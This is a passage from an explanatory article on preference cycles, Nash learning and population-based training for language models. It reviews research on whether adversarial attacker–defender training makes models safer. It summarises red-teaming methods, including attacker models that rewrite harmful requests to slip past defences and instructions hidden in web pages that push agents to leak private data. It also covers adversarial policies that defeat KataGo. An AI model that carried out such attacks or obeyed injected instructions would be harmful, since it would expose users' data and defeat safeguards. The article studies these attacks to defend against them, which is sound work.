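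Random sampling doesn't help the current policy reach the equilibrium either. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds that under a randomized version of the rule, play ends up concentrated on single options, much as in the bottom rows of the table.

### Averaging means keeping the past

The average behaves better for a reason that one can check on the car panel. After T rounds with this step size, ln(a/b) has changed by

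T × (1 − 3 × C's average share).

If C's average share stayed well away from one third, ln(a/b) would grow in proportion to T. Instead it swings back and forth, and the swings grow much more slowly than T. *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) states the general result that the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium if total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. A player's regret is how much better the best fixed choice in hindsight would have done.

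The obvious way to use the average is to save the policy from every round and pick one at random to answer each prompt. This requires a population of models, even though they are all past versions of one model. Storing every version of a large language model takes a great deal of memory, so Munos and colleagues, among others, look for methods in which the latest policy converges.

Since any mixture equals a single policy, a developer could save a batch of responses from each round and train one new model to imitate them all, which would be cheaper than running all the old models forever. If the new model imitated the old ones well, it would reproduce their average. The developer would use the past versions during training but would not have to release them, much as DeepMind trained AlphaStar in a league but entered single agents in the public matches.

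Averaging the weights of past models instead of their outputs takes even less compute. Munos and colleagues also try this, but the averaged model only approximates the true mixture.

### A penalty that stops the circling

RLHF already penalizes a policy for moving away from its starting point π₀, and the same penalty can stop the circling. With a penalty of strength β, the update becomes

new π(y) ∝ π(y)^(1 − ηβ) × π₀(y)^(ηβ) × exp(η × win rate of y against π).

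Each round now pulls the policy part of the way back to π₀ before rewarding the winners. On the car panel, with β at 0.1 and everything else unchanged, the policy settles within about eight rounds at 42 percent A, 23 percent B and 35 percent C, so the developer needs only the latest policy.

(The "regularized" in Mertikopoulos and colleagues' title refers to something else. It is a smoothing term in the learning rule whose influence fades as results accumulate, whereas the penalty here is part of the payoff and never fades.)

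However, the mix of 42, 23 and 35 percent isn't the equilibrium of the original game, which is one third each. It still leans towards the starting mix, and it loses 53 to 47 to an opponent that always gives C. A weaker penalty brings the target closer to the equilibrium but slows convergence. With β cut to 0.01, the target is within 1.5 percentage points of one third each, but the policy spirals outwards again unless the step size is below about 2. Even at the best fixed step size, the remaining distance halves only about every 130 rounds.

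### The main algorithms

Researchers have proposed many ways to improve on plain self-play. The main ones differ in the opponent they use and in what provably converges:

| Method | Opponent in training | What provably converges |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play preference optimization | The current policy | The average of all rounds |
| Nash-MD | A blend of the current and starting policies | The latest policy, with a penalty |
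| Extragradient preference optimization | The current policy, then a trial version one step ahead | The latest policy, with a penalty |
| Nash Prox | The current policy, with a second penalty | The latest policy, in a closely related version |
| Multiplayer Nash preference optimization | Several recent policies | The average of all rounds |

Swamy and colleagues' method, self-play preference optimization, aims for the Minimax Winner, another voting-theory name for the Nash equilibrium. Older methods trained two policies against each other, but Swamy and colleagues prove that one is enough. If two players start with the same policy and update it by the same rule, the symmetry of the game gives them the same feedback in every round, so they stay identical and only one needs to be stored.

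In practice, the method samples several attempts from the policy, has a judge compare them, and rewards each attempt by the share of comparisons it wins. When one option clearly beats all the others, the average approaches that option faster than in the general case.

The experiments didn't involve language models. In one, three groups of judges each ranked three options consistently, but their combined preferences formed a cycle, as on the car panel. The method learned the right mix almost exactly for various group sizes, while training on a reward model typically produced a model that always chose one option.

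In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot called Ant walked on a flat surface, which the judge divided into wedges around its centre. Ending up in one wedge lost to ending up in the wedge just ahead of it, and within a wedge, further from the centre was better. No direction is best, so a good solution spreads its final positions evenly around a circle. The robot did cover the circle about evenly over the course of training, but it did so by sweeping round and round, so stopping at any given moment would have produced a robot that mostly went one way. This is the clearest example of the problem in any of these papers.

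The practical version of the algorithm returns whichever saved policy does best on validation data, rather than the average. This makes sense if there is one best behaviour, but the guarantee no longer holds if there isn't.

Nash-MD changes the opponent to a blend of the current policy and the starting policy, and rewards responses for beating that blend. (MD stands for mirror descent, the family of methods that includes multiplicative weights.) Munos and colleagues prove that the latest policy's distance from the penalized equilibrium, measured by KL, is at most 8 / (β²(T + 1)) after T rounds. Because this bound applies to the latest policy, nobody has to store old ones, but the bound is loose. On the car panel with β at 0.1, the bound doesn't fall below the distance at the start of training until about round 30,000. Real convergence may be much faster.

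Extragradient preference optimization comes from Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*. Each round has two parts:

1. Take a trial step from the current policy, as in ordinary self-play.
2. Go back to where the round began, and take the real step using win rates against the trial policy.

Looking one step ahead cancels the outward push. On the car panel, even without a penalty, the first round moves the policy from 50, 25 and 25 percent to 45, 21 and 34, and the product of the shares rises instead of falling. Zhou and colleagues prove that with a penalty, the error shrinks by a constant factor each round. If the win rates are noisy, the error stops shrinking at a level that depends on the noise.

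This guarantee is much faster than Nash-MD's, but it slows as the number of possible responses, N, grows, because the proof requires a step size of at most 1 / (β + 2N + 1). This limit is fine with three responses. With a thousand responses and β at 0.1, the error bound takes about 14,000 rounds to halve, and a language model has vastly more than a thousand possible responses.

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) proves that plain self-play converges if the penalty is strong enough, but leaves open whether a strong penalty is necessary. Its method, Nash Prox, addresses the trouble with weak penalties by adding a second penalty for moving away from a recent version of the policy, which makes each stage of training stable. The recent version then catches up with the policy, so over many stages the second penalty doesn't keep the policy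 from reaching its target. In practice, the recent version is one extra model whose weights are a moving average of the policy's, so a developer keeps two reference models in memory instead of a whole history of past policies.

### What happened with language models

Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summarizing text, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. They compared 14 models, including one trained with ordinary RLHF and several versions of Nash-MD that blended in different amounts of the starting policy. The best version blended in only a little. It beat all 13 other models, including RLHF by 60 to 40. Plain self-play lost to RLHF 49 to 51.

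The paper does not claim that Nash learning is better than RLHF, because Nash learning used a preference model and RLHF used a reward model, and one of those models may have been more accurate than the other.

The results contain a cycle. One of the models built by averaging past weights beat RLHF, RLHF beat self-play, and self-play beat the averaged model. Each margin was about 51 to 49, so the cycle could easily be noise. It also doesn't matter for choosing a model, because the best version of Nash-MD beat all three.

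Zhou and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma-2-2B, with several algorithms on prompts about safety. They used another small model as the judge, both in training and in the final comparison. Here are some of the results for the best checkpoint of each method against the starting model:

| Method | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Extragradient preference optimization | 77.4% |
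| Nash-MD, with Zhou and colleagues' implementation | 72.9% |
| Self-play with a penalty | 72.8% |
| Magnetic preference optimization, another equilibrium method | 71.9% |
| Nash-MD, with the older implementation | 55.2% |

The gap between the two versions of Nash-MD is far bigger than the gaps between most of the algorithms, so implementation seems to matter more here than the choice of proof behind the algorithm.

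Zhou and colleagues describe their judge as non-transitive because magnetic preference optimization did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the starting model but beat Nash-MD head to head. These results don't form a majority cycle, since ranking magnetic preference optimization first, Nash-MD second and the starting model last agrees with every majority. The log-odds around the three models sum to only about 0.19, compared with 0.41 for the 60 percent example.

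Tiapkin and colleagues report the most informative results, because they ran the same methods on games they had made up and on a language model. In the made-up games, which Bradley–Terry can't represent, every rival method's policy at times got easier to beat during training. Online DPO, which repeats direct preference optimization on fresh responses and keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption, diverged.

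Then they trained Gemma-3-4B and had a larger model judge the results. Nash Prox beat online DPO 53 to 47 and online IPO 56 to 44. Online IPO is a form of self-play that aims at the equilibrium, so it should have beaten online DPO if cycles were the main difficulty, but it lost 47 to 53. Online DPO fails when preferences cycle strongly, yet it did fine on a real model, which suggests that the judge's preferences on these prompts didn't cycle enough to matter.

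Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD and extragradient preference optimization out of that comparison because they estimated that each configuration would take on the order of a thousand GPU-hours.

### Training against several opponents

The method in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the populations used in game-playing AI. Wu, Huang and colleagues argue that a policy trained against a single opponent is prone to "oscillatory behavior" and reflects too narrow a range of what people prefer. They therefore train the policy against a weighted set of its own recent versions. The goal is still a single model, because all the players have the same policy in the equilibrium they aim for.

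They trained Gemma-2-9B for three rounds and had GPT-5-mini judge the results:

| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.2 | 45.0 |
| Direct preference optimization | 54.4 | 45.6 |
| Best earlier equilibrium method | 56.1 | 48.0 |
| Several past opponents | 57.3 | 52.3 |

The gain on Arena-Hard is respectable. But it can't have come from handling cycles, because the training labels came from a reward model, whose preferences never cycle. Training against past opponents may have helped by making learning steadier, which would be useful whether or not preferences cycle. Wu and colleagues also don't measure the oscillation that motivates their method.

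Another version gives each player its own reward model, to represent judges with different standards. The game is then no longer symmetric, and training is no longer guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. The three resulting models scored between 50.3 and 51.2 on Arena-Hard, slightly below the simpler version.

### Whether modelling cycles pays

The preference models described earlier read both responses together, so comparing K responses with one another takes about K² model evaluations. The order of the two responses can also affect the result.

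Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with what they call a general preference model. It reads each response once and gives it a list of numbers, or vector, in place of a single score. In the simplest case the vector has two numbers. If A has the vector (a₁, a₂) and B has (b₁, b₂), the log-odds of preferring A to B are

a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

Swapping A and B flips the sign, so the order of the two responses can't matter. Each vector is an arrow from the centre of a circle, and the result is the product of the two lengths and the sine of the angle from A to B. A response therefore beats everything less than half a turn ahead of it. The car panel can be represented by arrows for A, B and C that are a third of a turn apart and about 0.89 long. Each log-odds is then 0.69, which gives the two-to-one majorities.

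Bradley–Terry is the special case where every response has the same second number. If that number is 1, the formula becomes a₁ − b₁, a difference of scores. With longer vectors, the model can represent any preference matrix with no 0 or 100 percent entries.

Huang and colleagues point out that with two numbers per response, the model can't represent a cycle together with a response that beats everything in it. The arrows in a cycle point all the way round the circle, so they can't all be less than half a turn ahead of the winner. Longer vectors can handle any particular case, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed length, some arrangement of the cycle makes a winner impossible. Their hybrid model adds an ordinary score to the vector, and a response with a high enough score beats everything in the cycle, however the cycle is arranged.

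Both models learn cycles when the data contain them. Zhang and colleagues report nearly perfect accuracy on cyclic data, where Bradley–Terry does no better than guessing. Huang and colleagues trained on sets of four responses, with three in a cycle and a fourth that beat them all. Accuracy first rose from 50 to 75 percent as the models learned to spot the winner, which is the accuracy expected from getting the three pairs with the winner right and guessing on the three pairs in the cycle. It then rose towards 100 percent as they learned the cycle. The hybrid learned faster and ended up more accurate than the general preference model.

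These cycles were artificial, however, and nobody had said they preferred the responses in that pattern. The researchers took responses rated on several qualities, such as honesty and helpfulness, and chose three so that each beat the next on a different quality. They then labelled each pair by whichever quality completed the cycle.

On ordinary data the benefit is small. Huang and colleagues trained all three kinds of model on the same comparisons and tested them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that mostly asks a model to pick the best of four responses:

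| | Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93 | 70.10 |
| General preference model, 2 numbers | 55.32 | 70.08 |
| General preference model, 4 numbers | 56.40 | 69.69 |
| Hybrid, 2 numbers and a score | 57.63 | 70.95 |
| Hybrid, 4 numbers and a score | 57.12 | 70.67 |

The hybrid beat the best rival by 1.23 points with Gemma and 0.85 with Llama. The general preference model, which can represent cycles, did no better than Bradley–Terry with Llama.

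Even the hybrid's gain is hard to attribute to cycles. A benchmark with responses labeled right or wrong contains few cycles, and design details that have little to do with cycles changed the scores by similar amounts. Removing the rule that fixes the length of the vectors lowered one Llama result by 0.97 points and raised the other by 0.58. Skywork gained far more on other benchmarks by cleaning its data while keeping the Bradley–Terry formula.

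The vectors also don't isolate cycles very cleanly. In theory they should average to zero, so that they carry no information about the overall ranking. In one trained model the average was about (0.13, −0.51), and Huang and colleagues accept that the supposedly cyclic part may capture some of the ranking.

They also used each preference model to train a chatbot by self-play. With preference models built on Gemma-2B, the chatbot trained with the full hybrid method scored 46.8 on Arena-Hard, compared with 42.1 for the general preference model and 40.9 for Bradley–Terry. This is a bigger difference, but the judges were GPT models, which have the usual flaws of AI judges. The full method also uses the schedule described earlier, which starts with the ranking part alone and keeps the cyclic part below half its normal weight for all three rounds.

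The policy did better on AlpacaEval when it learned the ranking first. It scored 41.9 with the usual schedule, which follows that order, 40.6 when both parts kept their normal weight throughout, and 38.7 when training started with the cyclic part alone. This hints that the ranking part was important, but doesn't show how much the cyclic part contributed.

### Has anyone seen a language model go round in circles?

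None of these papers reports a measured case of a language model circling during preference training. Munos and colleagues warn on mathematical grounds that policies may oscillate, while Wu and colleagues only assert it. Tiapkin and colleagues saw uneven progress in made-up games, and Swamy and colleagues saw circling in a simulated robot.

To measure circling, researchers would have to save the model at regular intervals and play each version against all the earlier ones, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar. If training were circling, some later versions would lose to earlier ones. A rising win rate against the starting model, which most of these papers report, can't reveal this, because every policy on the car panel's loop could easily beat a bad enough starting model.

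Current experiments may also be too short to show cycling. Wu et al. and Huang et al. both train for three rounds. Even a policy that jumped straight to the best reply each round would need all three to complete the car panel's cycle once, and a penalty for moving away from the starting model would slow or stop it. Developers who train for much longer with a weaker penalty would have more reason to check for cycling.

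## Whether training against a population makes a model safer

A model trained against only one attacker or one fixed list of dangerous prompts may have weaknesses that other attackers would find. Training against a varied population of attackers should expose more of these weaknesses before release. This safety argument doesn't depend on people's preferences forming cycles.

Training against a single attacker can also produce a cycle. Suppose the attacker has two tricks. The model learns to resist the first, so the attacker switches to the second. While learning to resist the second, the model forgets how to resist the first, and the attacker switches back. This can happen even if everyone agrees on how safe each response is. A model that resists both tricks ends the cycle, as the expert did in the toy game with rock, paper and scissors. If the developer keeps training the model against old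 attackers as well, it has to learn both defences.

### Go programs that lose to a weak player

Go is a good test of the argument because programs trained by self-play are far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary program on games against frozen copies of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see the network's weights.

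The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo didn't search ahead, and training it took 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule against early passing and trained another adversary. This one got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo often didn't detect the danger until one move before the capture. The researchers call this a cyclic attack because of the ring's shape, and the term is unrelated to preference cycles.

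The ring attack won 97 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a measure of how much KataGo searches. At that setting, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, the attack still won 72 percent. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from game records and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time.

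The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats human amateurs, yet the amateurs beat the adversary. Wang, Gleave and colleagues offer this as evidence against the spinning-top claim that cycles become less common as players get stronger. If those were the only three players, Nash clustering would put them all in the same cluster, even though KataGo beats professionals. The spinning-top researchers couldn't have detected such a cycle in the small games they measured, because they sampled general-purpose players and didn't train any to exploit a particular opponent.

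Go has an unbeatable strategy, by the argument given earlier for chess, so the result doesn't show that a single player must have such gaps. KataGo is further from the tip than its record against ordinary opponents suggests. This weakens the advice that an agent that starts out strong needs few opponents, at least for a developer who expects deliberate attacks.

### Nine rounds of repair

KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. A version from May 2023 won all 50 test games against the original adversary with only 32 visits per move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues then trained the adversary further, using about half as much compute as the first time, and it won 47 percent of games against that version at 4,096 visits per move.

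Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* One was more of the developer's training. A December 2023 version of KataGo had received over twice as much, but a new ring adversary beat it in 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits. Another adversary used an unrelated trick and won 91 percent of games at 512 visits.

To test whether the usual kind of neural network caused the weakness, the researchers also built a strong Go program on a different kind. It lost 78 percent of its games to a ring adversary. They suspect self-play is the cause, because playing an identical opponent may give a program little incentive to explore unusual positions.

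The remaining defence came closest to population training. In each of nine rounds, the researchers trained a defender against the latest adversary, then trained a new adversary against that defender. The defender played 18 percent of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Its training data also kept games from all the earlier rounds, which prevented the forgetting described above. With at least 16 visits, each defender could typically beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones.

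New adversaries still beat the final defender. The ninth-round adversary took 26 percent as much computing to train as the defender did, and it won 42 percent of games even when the defender searched with 65,536 visits. The researchers trained another adversary without the intermediate defenders. It took less than 5 percent of the defender's computing and won 81 percent of games at 512 visits, but only 4 percent at 4,096. The defence had made attacks that took little computing to train less effective against a defender that searches more, but it had not stopped stronger attacks.

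These results count against the idea that a developer can fix the weaknesses left by self-play just by adding adversaries. They are weaker evidence against training on a varied population, because all nine adversaries used versions of the same ring attack. The differences between versions hardly matter to a human player, but the defender had to learn each one almost from scratch. Tseng and colleagues suggest that response oracles might find such attacks automatically and train the defender to resist them, but they didn't test this. They also found that training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders, so a much larger and more varied set would need a lot of computing unless attacks became easier to find.

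### Language models that attack and defend

A prompt attack resembles a board game more than a comparison of two finished responses does, because the defender sees the attacker's move before replying. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) applied policy-space response oracles to prompt attacks in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*. They kept one population of attackers and another of defenders, all language models with 3 billion parameters. An attacker and a defender held a three-round conversation, and a separate model scored each reply for toxicity. Attackers also earned a bonus for differing from one another.

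Human-written attacks from the training set succeeded 52 percent of the time against the original defender and 1 percent of the time against the final one. The attackers also got stronger, and their success rate against the original defender rose from 40 to 70 percent. When the final populations played each other, about 10 percent of attacks succeeded.

For comparison, the researchers trained a defender against one fixed attacker. Its average toxicity score, where negative is safe, was −9.65 against that attacker but +7.43 against the population's attackers. An attacker trained against a fixed defender failed in the same way, scoring +10.02 against that defender but −6.90 against the population's defenders.

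This is good evidence against training with a fixed opponent. But the population has more opponents than the baseline, and they also keep changing, so a single attacker that kept learning might have done just as well. The helpfulness results don't test the population either, because they compare conversations of different lengths. Training on three or more rounds gave a better balance of helpfulness and safety than training on one or two.

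Ma, Yang and colleagues also say they found a spinning top, which they think confirms the need for a population. Their evidence for the spinning top is that the spread of the payoffs grew during training and then shrank. A wide spread can simply mean that some models were much stronger than others, so it isn't evidence of cycles.

### One model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, train one model against itself rather than against a population, using a method called Self-RedTeam. As attacker, the model rewrites a harmful request to get past the defences, or a harmless request to look dangerous. As defender, it should refuse the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones, so it can't win by refusing everything. An AI judge decides which side wins.

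The researchers prove that if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, every response is safe according to the judge. They assume that a plain refusal scores zero and that any score of zero or more counts as safe. The argument is short:

1. The defender could refuse every prompt, so at equilibrium its average score is at least zero.
2. If some prompt led to a score below that average, the attacker would do better by sending that prompt every time, and the game wouldn't be at equilibrium.
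3. Every prompt therefore leads to a score of at least zero.

The theorem doesn't show that training gets there, and in practice it didn't. Here are the results for a model with 14 billion parameters, compared with the same model trained on a fixed set of attacks. Both trained versions also practised on ordinary conversations to preserve their helpfulness:

| | Attacks that succeed, WildJailbreak | Attacks that succeed, HarmBench | Harmless but suspicious-looking prompts answered | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
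|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.2% | 13.1% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 50.5% | 8.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play | 37.2% | 6.4% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

The model trained by self-play was safer and scored slightly higher for helpfulness on AlpacaEval 2, but it refused a few more harmless prompts. Its safety improved less against attacks spread over several messages, whose success rate fell from 76 to 66 percent.

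Training against a changing opponent also produced some of the variety that people hope to get from a population. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86 percent of its attacks, while with self-play no tactic appeared in more than 30 percent of attacks.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, train the attacker and defender as separate models. They argue that a zero-sum game is too easy for the attacker, which can win by getting the defender to write gibberish. In their method, AdvGame, the attacker wins only by getting the defender to treat a harmful request as harmless or the reverse. The attacks can come from a moving average of the attacker's past weights, which draws on earlier versions of the attacker without storing them as separate opponents.

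AdvGame seems to work better than using one model as both attacker and defender. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports a method that let through far fewer attacks than Self-RedTeam. AdvGame matched that method on two benchmarks and beat it on two others. The paper also reports that a 7-billion-parameter defender became more robust when it trained with a 14-billion-parameter attacker instead of one its own size. A developer with a limited budget may therefore do as well with one stronger attacker as with several weak ones.

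### All past attackers or only the latest

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing training against a population with training against a single changing opponent. An agent carries out tasks on web pages while an attacker hides instructions in the pages to make the agent reveal private information. The system saves a copy of the attacker after each round of training. The agent trains against attackers drawn at random from all the saved copies, while the attacker trains only against the latest agent.

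The researchers also trained an agent that faced only the latest attacker. They tested both agents on new tasks:

| | Original model | Latest attacker only | All past attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, average | 19% | 15% | 12% |
| Attack success, strongest attacker | 55% | 41% | 34% |
| Tasks completed, average | 31% | 48% | 48% |

Training against the population lowered the attack rate without reducing the number of tasks the agent completed. But the strongest attacker came from the same training run as the population-trained agent, so only that agent had practised against closely related attacks. A fairer test would use strong attackers that neither agent had trained with. The averages also don't show why the population helped. The other agent may have forgotten old defences or seen fewer kinds of attack.

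Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, store past attacks instead of past attackers. They divide attacks into 120 types, by the kind of harm and the style of the prompt, and reward the attacker for using neglected types. Successful attacks go into a pool. The defender practises on new attacks and on old ones from the pool, especially those that still seem likely to work. The main comparison is with *MAGIC* (2026), which trains a separate attacker and defender in turns without the pool or the reward for variety. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter model:

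| | WildJailbreak attacks | Unfamiliar automated attack | Multi-message attacks | Harmless prompts answered | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.1% | 75.0% | 94.9% | 94.0% | 33.7% |
| Self-RedTeam | 44.2% | 66.9% | 89.9% | 90.4% | 34.3% |
| *MAGIC* | 19.8% | 54.7% | 85.4% | 94.5% | 33.2% |
| DACE | 6.8% | 42.8% | 79.1% | 94.0% | 36.0% |

The first three columns give the share of attacks that succeeded. DACE had the lowest share in all three, but a multi-message attack still worked on 79 percent of the harmful goals in the test, which allows ten attempts per goal and counts a goal as reached if any attempt works. On a different base model, DACE answered 89 percent of harmless prompts, compared with 93 percent for *MAGIC*.

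The attackers' results are better evidence that a single changing opponent can get stuck. Halfway through training, the attacker from *MAGIC* succeeded 44 percent of the time against four models it hadn't trained with. By the end it succeeded only 14 percent of the time, while an untrained attacker succeeded 33 percent of the time. DACE's attacker improved from 63 to 68 percent over the same period. A defender that trains with an attacker that is getting worse can appear safe because it no longer faces good attacks.

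DACE adds both the memory and the reward for variety, so its lead over *MAGIC* doesn't show how much each contributed. Neither addition requires a population of models, and a pool of old prompts takes much less storage and compute than a collection of old attackers.

*FORK* (2026) saves every version of its attacker and defender and uses response oracles to choose opponents, on the grounds that training only against the latest opponent can reopen old weaknesses. *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* (2026), a position paper, proposes two populations that take turns adapting but doesn't offer a new algorithm.

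### A population that tunes settings

*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) applies population-based training, the tuning method mentioned earlier, to language models. The method trains eight copies of a model on tasks with checkable results, such as puzzles and programming, and the copies never play against each other. A copy that falls well behind has its weights replaced with those of a stronger one, and random changes to the training settings let the group try new ones.

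The researchers compared this with eight independent runs that used the same amount of computing. The population had a higher average score on all four benchmarks. On a set of logic puzzles, the final accuracies were:

| | Average of the eight | Copy with the best validation score |
|---|---|---|
| Well-tuned settings, independent runs | 75.4% | 78.0% |
| Well-tuned settings, population | 77.6% | 78.1% |
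| Poor settings, independent runs | 40.9% | 45.9% |
| Poor settings, population | 76.4% | 76.7% |

The method made training work despite poor settings. With good settings, though, a developer who planned to release only the best copy would have gained almost nothing from it on these puzzles.

The study doesn't test safety or preference cycles. Its success also isn't evidence that varied opponents help, because copying the strongest models makes the group more alike, and the members of an opponent population must stay different.

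### One judge for everyone

An adversary that beats KataGo has found a real weakness, because the rules of Go determine the winner. In most of the language model experiments, an AI judge decides who wins. If the judge mistakes some kind of harmful answer for a safe one, an attacker gets no reward for finding it and a defender gets no penalty for giving it. A hundred attackers trained on that judge's verdicts could all miss the same problem. *ARES* is a method for repairing both the model and its judge, motivated by the concern that an imperfect reward model can be a single point of failure.

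Liu, Jiang and colleagues reply that their gains don't depend on the judge used in training. A model they trained with one judge still showed improvements when they tested it with another. It also did better on benchmarks with predefined labels, and its gains against automated attacks remained when other judges scored the results. Yu and colleagues likewise trained their defender with one judge, then used another, GPT-4o, to test it against unfamiliar attacks.

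These checks make it unlikely that the defenders only learned one judge's quirks, but they are less able to rule out mistakes that judges share. Suppose two judges each miss 10 percent of harmful answers. If their mistakes are independent, only 1 percent get past both, but if they miss the same answers, 10 percent still do. Judges trained on similar data may be closer to the second case.

The objection is weaker when a program can check for the harm directly. Wang, Li and colleagues detect leaks by searching the agent's output for the private information, so there is no judge's opinion to exploit. But such a check covers only the harms someone thought to check for, and it could miss information the agent has disguised.

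### Harmful members, costs and audits

Attacker–defender training deliberately produces a model that is good at causing harm. Paulus and colleagues argue that the attacker and defender must be separate models, because a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is unsafe to release as a defender. Self-RedTeam's good benchmark scores don't fully resolve this concern, because a model might refuse harmful requests from ordinary users but still write attacks when given the attacker's instructions.

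Separate attackers create a security problem instead, since someone could steal or misuse them, and a developer who stores a whole population has more of them to protect. DACE's attacker succeeded 65 percent of the time against Gemini-2.5-Flash, a commercial model it hadn't trained with. The same ability makes attackers useful for testing other models, as Paulus and colleagues propose to do with theirs.

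The extra computing resources needed depend on the method. Self-RedTeam took 44 to 48 percent longer than training on fixed attacks because the model had to write new attacks during training. Wang, Li and colleagues draw one past attacker at random for each training episode, which doesn't increase the number of episodes, but the developer has to store the old models and load them when needed. Response oracles need more computation because they require results for every pairing of attacker and defender. Fifteen attackers and fifteen defenders make 225 pairings, in addition to the training runs that produce the models.

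The work of auditing depends mainly on how many models the developer releases. The agent trained against all past attackers is a single model, so an auditor has only that one to examine. The equilibrium that Ma, Yang and colleagues compute is a mixture of several defenders, and a company that deployed it would have to check each one. If each of eight models independently had a 1 percent chance of a serious hidden flaw, the chance that at least one was flawed would be about 8 percent. A flaw in one model would affect only the users given that model, but an attacker who could keep retrying until the flawed model answered would remove most of that protection. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much work auditing a population would add.

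## Whether one model or several would be more faithful to people who disagree

Several models could be worth the extra auditing if they were more faithful than a single model to people who disagree. Whether they are depends on what "faithful" means. A model could follow majorities, maximize its users' average satisfaction, or give each minority a share of the answers. These goals can conflict even when there are only two replies and no cycle.

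Suppose 60 percent of users slightly prefer reply A. On a scale from 0 to 1, they value A at 0.6 and B at 0.5. The other 40 percent value B at 1 and A at 0. Each goal then leads to a different policy:

| Goal | Policy | Value to the 60 percent | Value to the 40 percent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | Always A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Highest average | Always B | 0.50 | 1 | 0.70 |
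| Proportional shares | A 60% of the time, B 40% | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

### Following majorities

Maura-Rivero and colleagues want a model to follow majorities where they are consistent and to mix its answers where they aren't. The voting rule they recommend, maximal lotteries, dates from the 1960s and works in two steps:

1. For each pair of responses, count the people who prefer the first and subtract those who prefer the second. The result is the margin.
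2. Find a lottery, meaning a probability distribution over responses, whose average margin against every other lottery is zero or more.

If N people vote and a share P of them prefer the first response, the margin is N × (2P − 1). Using margins instead of shares as the payoffs doesn't change which policies are unbeaten, so a maximal lottery is the equilibrium that Nash learning aims for. Indifferent people count as half a vote for each response. This already happens in ordinary comparison data if they choose at random when a developer asks them to pick.

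In 1950, Kenneth Arrow published a theorem showing that no ordinary voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The main theoretical attraction of maximal lotteries is a proof, cited by Maura-Rivero and colleagues, that they are the only rule that meets versions of those conditions adapted to chance. One condition is that irrelevant options shouldn't affect the outcome. Removing a response that a maximal lottery never uses leaves the lottery unbeaten. But in the car panel, the lottery uses reply B, and removing it changes the equilibrium from an even mix to C every time, because C beats A.

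The researchers tested the idea by training Gemma 2 2B to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 simulated comparisons. With the preferences of the five people described earlier, the RLHF model nearly always answered red, although a majority preferred blue. When green was left out, it answered blue. Swamy and colleagues' self-play method produced blue both times. When three equal groups formed a cycle, the self-play model gave each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on green. This is encouraging because self-play doesn't guarantee that its latest policy will reach that mix, but the model had only three one-word answers to choose from.

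### Average satisfaction

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how much user satisfaction, or utility, a method can lose by learning only from comparisons. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio between the highest average utility any policy could achieve and the average utility of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 2 means that users could get only half the average utility that the best policy would give them.

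In their model, each user values every response between 0 and 1 and picks x over y with probability

σ(t × (u(x) − u(y))),

where u is that user's own valuation. This is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to each person separately, so people can still disagree completely. The number t, which the paper calls the temperature, measures how reliably people pick the response they value more. If someone would pick their least favourite response over their favourite 1 percent of the time, t is about 4.6.

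Unreliable choices are useful because they show how much people care. In the opening example with t at 4.6, the 60 percent who slightly prefer A would pick it only 61 percent of the time, while the other 40 percent would almost always pick B. B would therefore win 63 to 37, and it also has the higher average value. If everyone always picked the reply they valued more, A would win 60 to 40, and the votes would not show that its supporters preferred it only slightly.

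Even unlimited votes can't always identify the best response. Suppose 19 percent of users value response *a* at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 81 percent value *a* at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The small group picks *a* over any other response 99 percent of the time and the large group does so 39 percent of the time, so *a* gets 50 percent of the votes overall. Every pair of responses ties, so the votes don't distinguish *a* from the others, even though its average utility is 0.19 and every other response's is 0.08. If there are many responses, a method that has to guess will rarely choose *a*.

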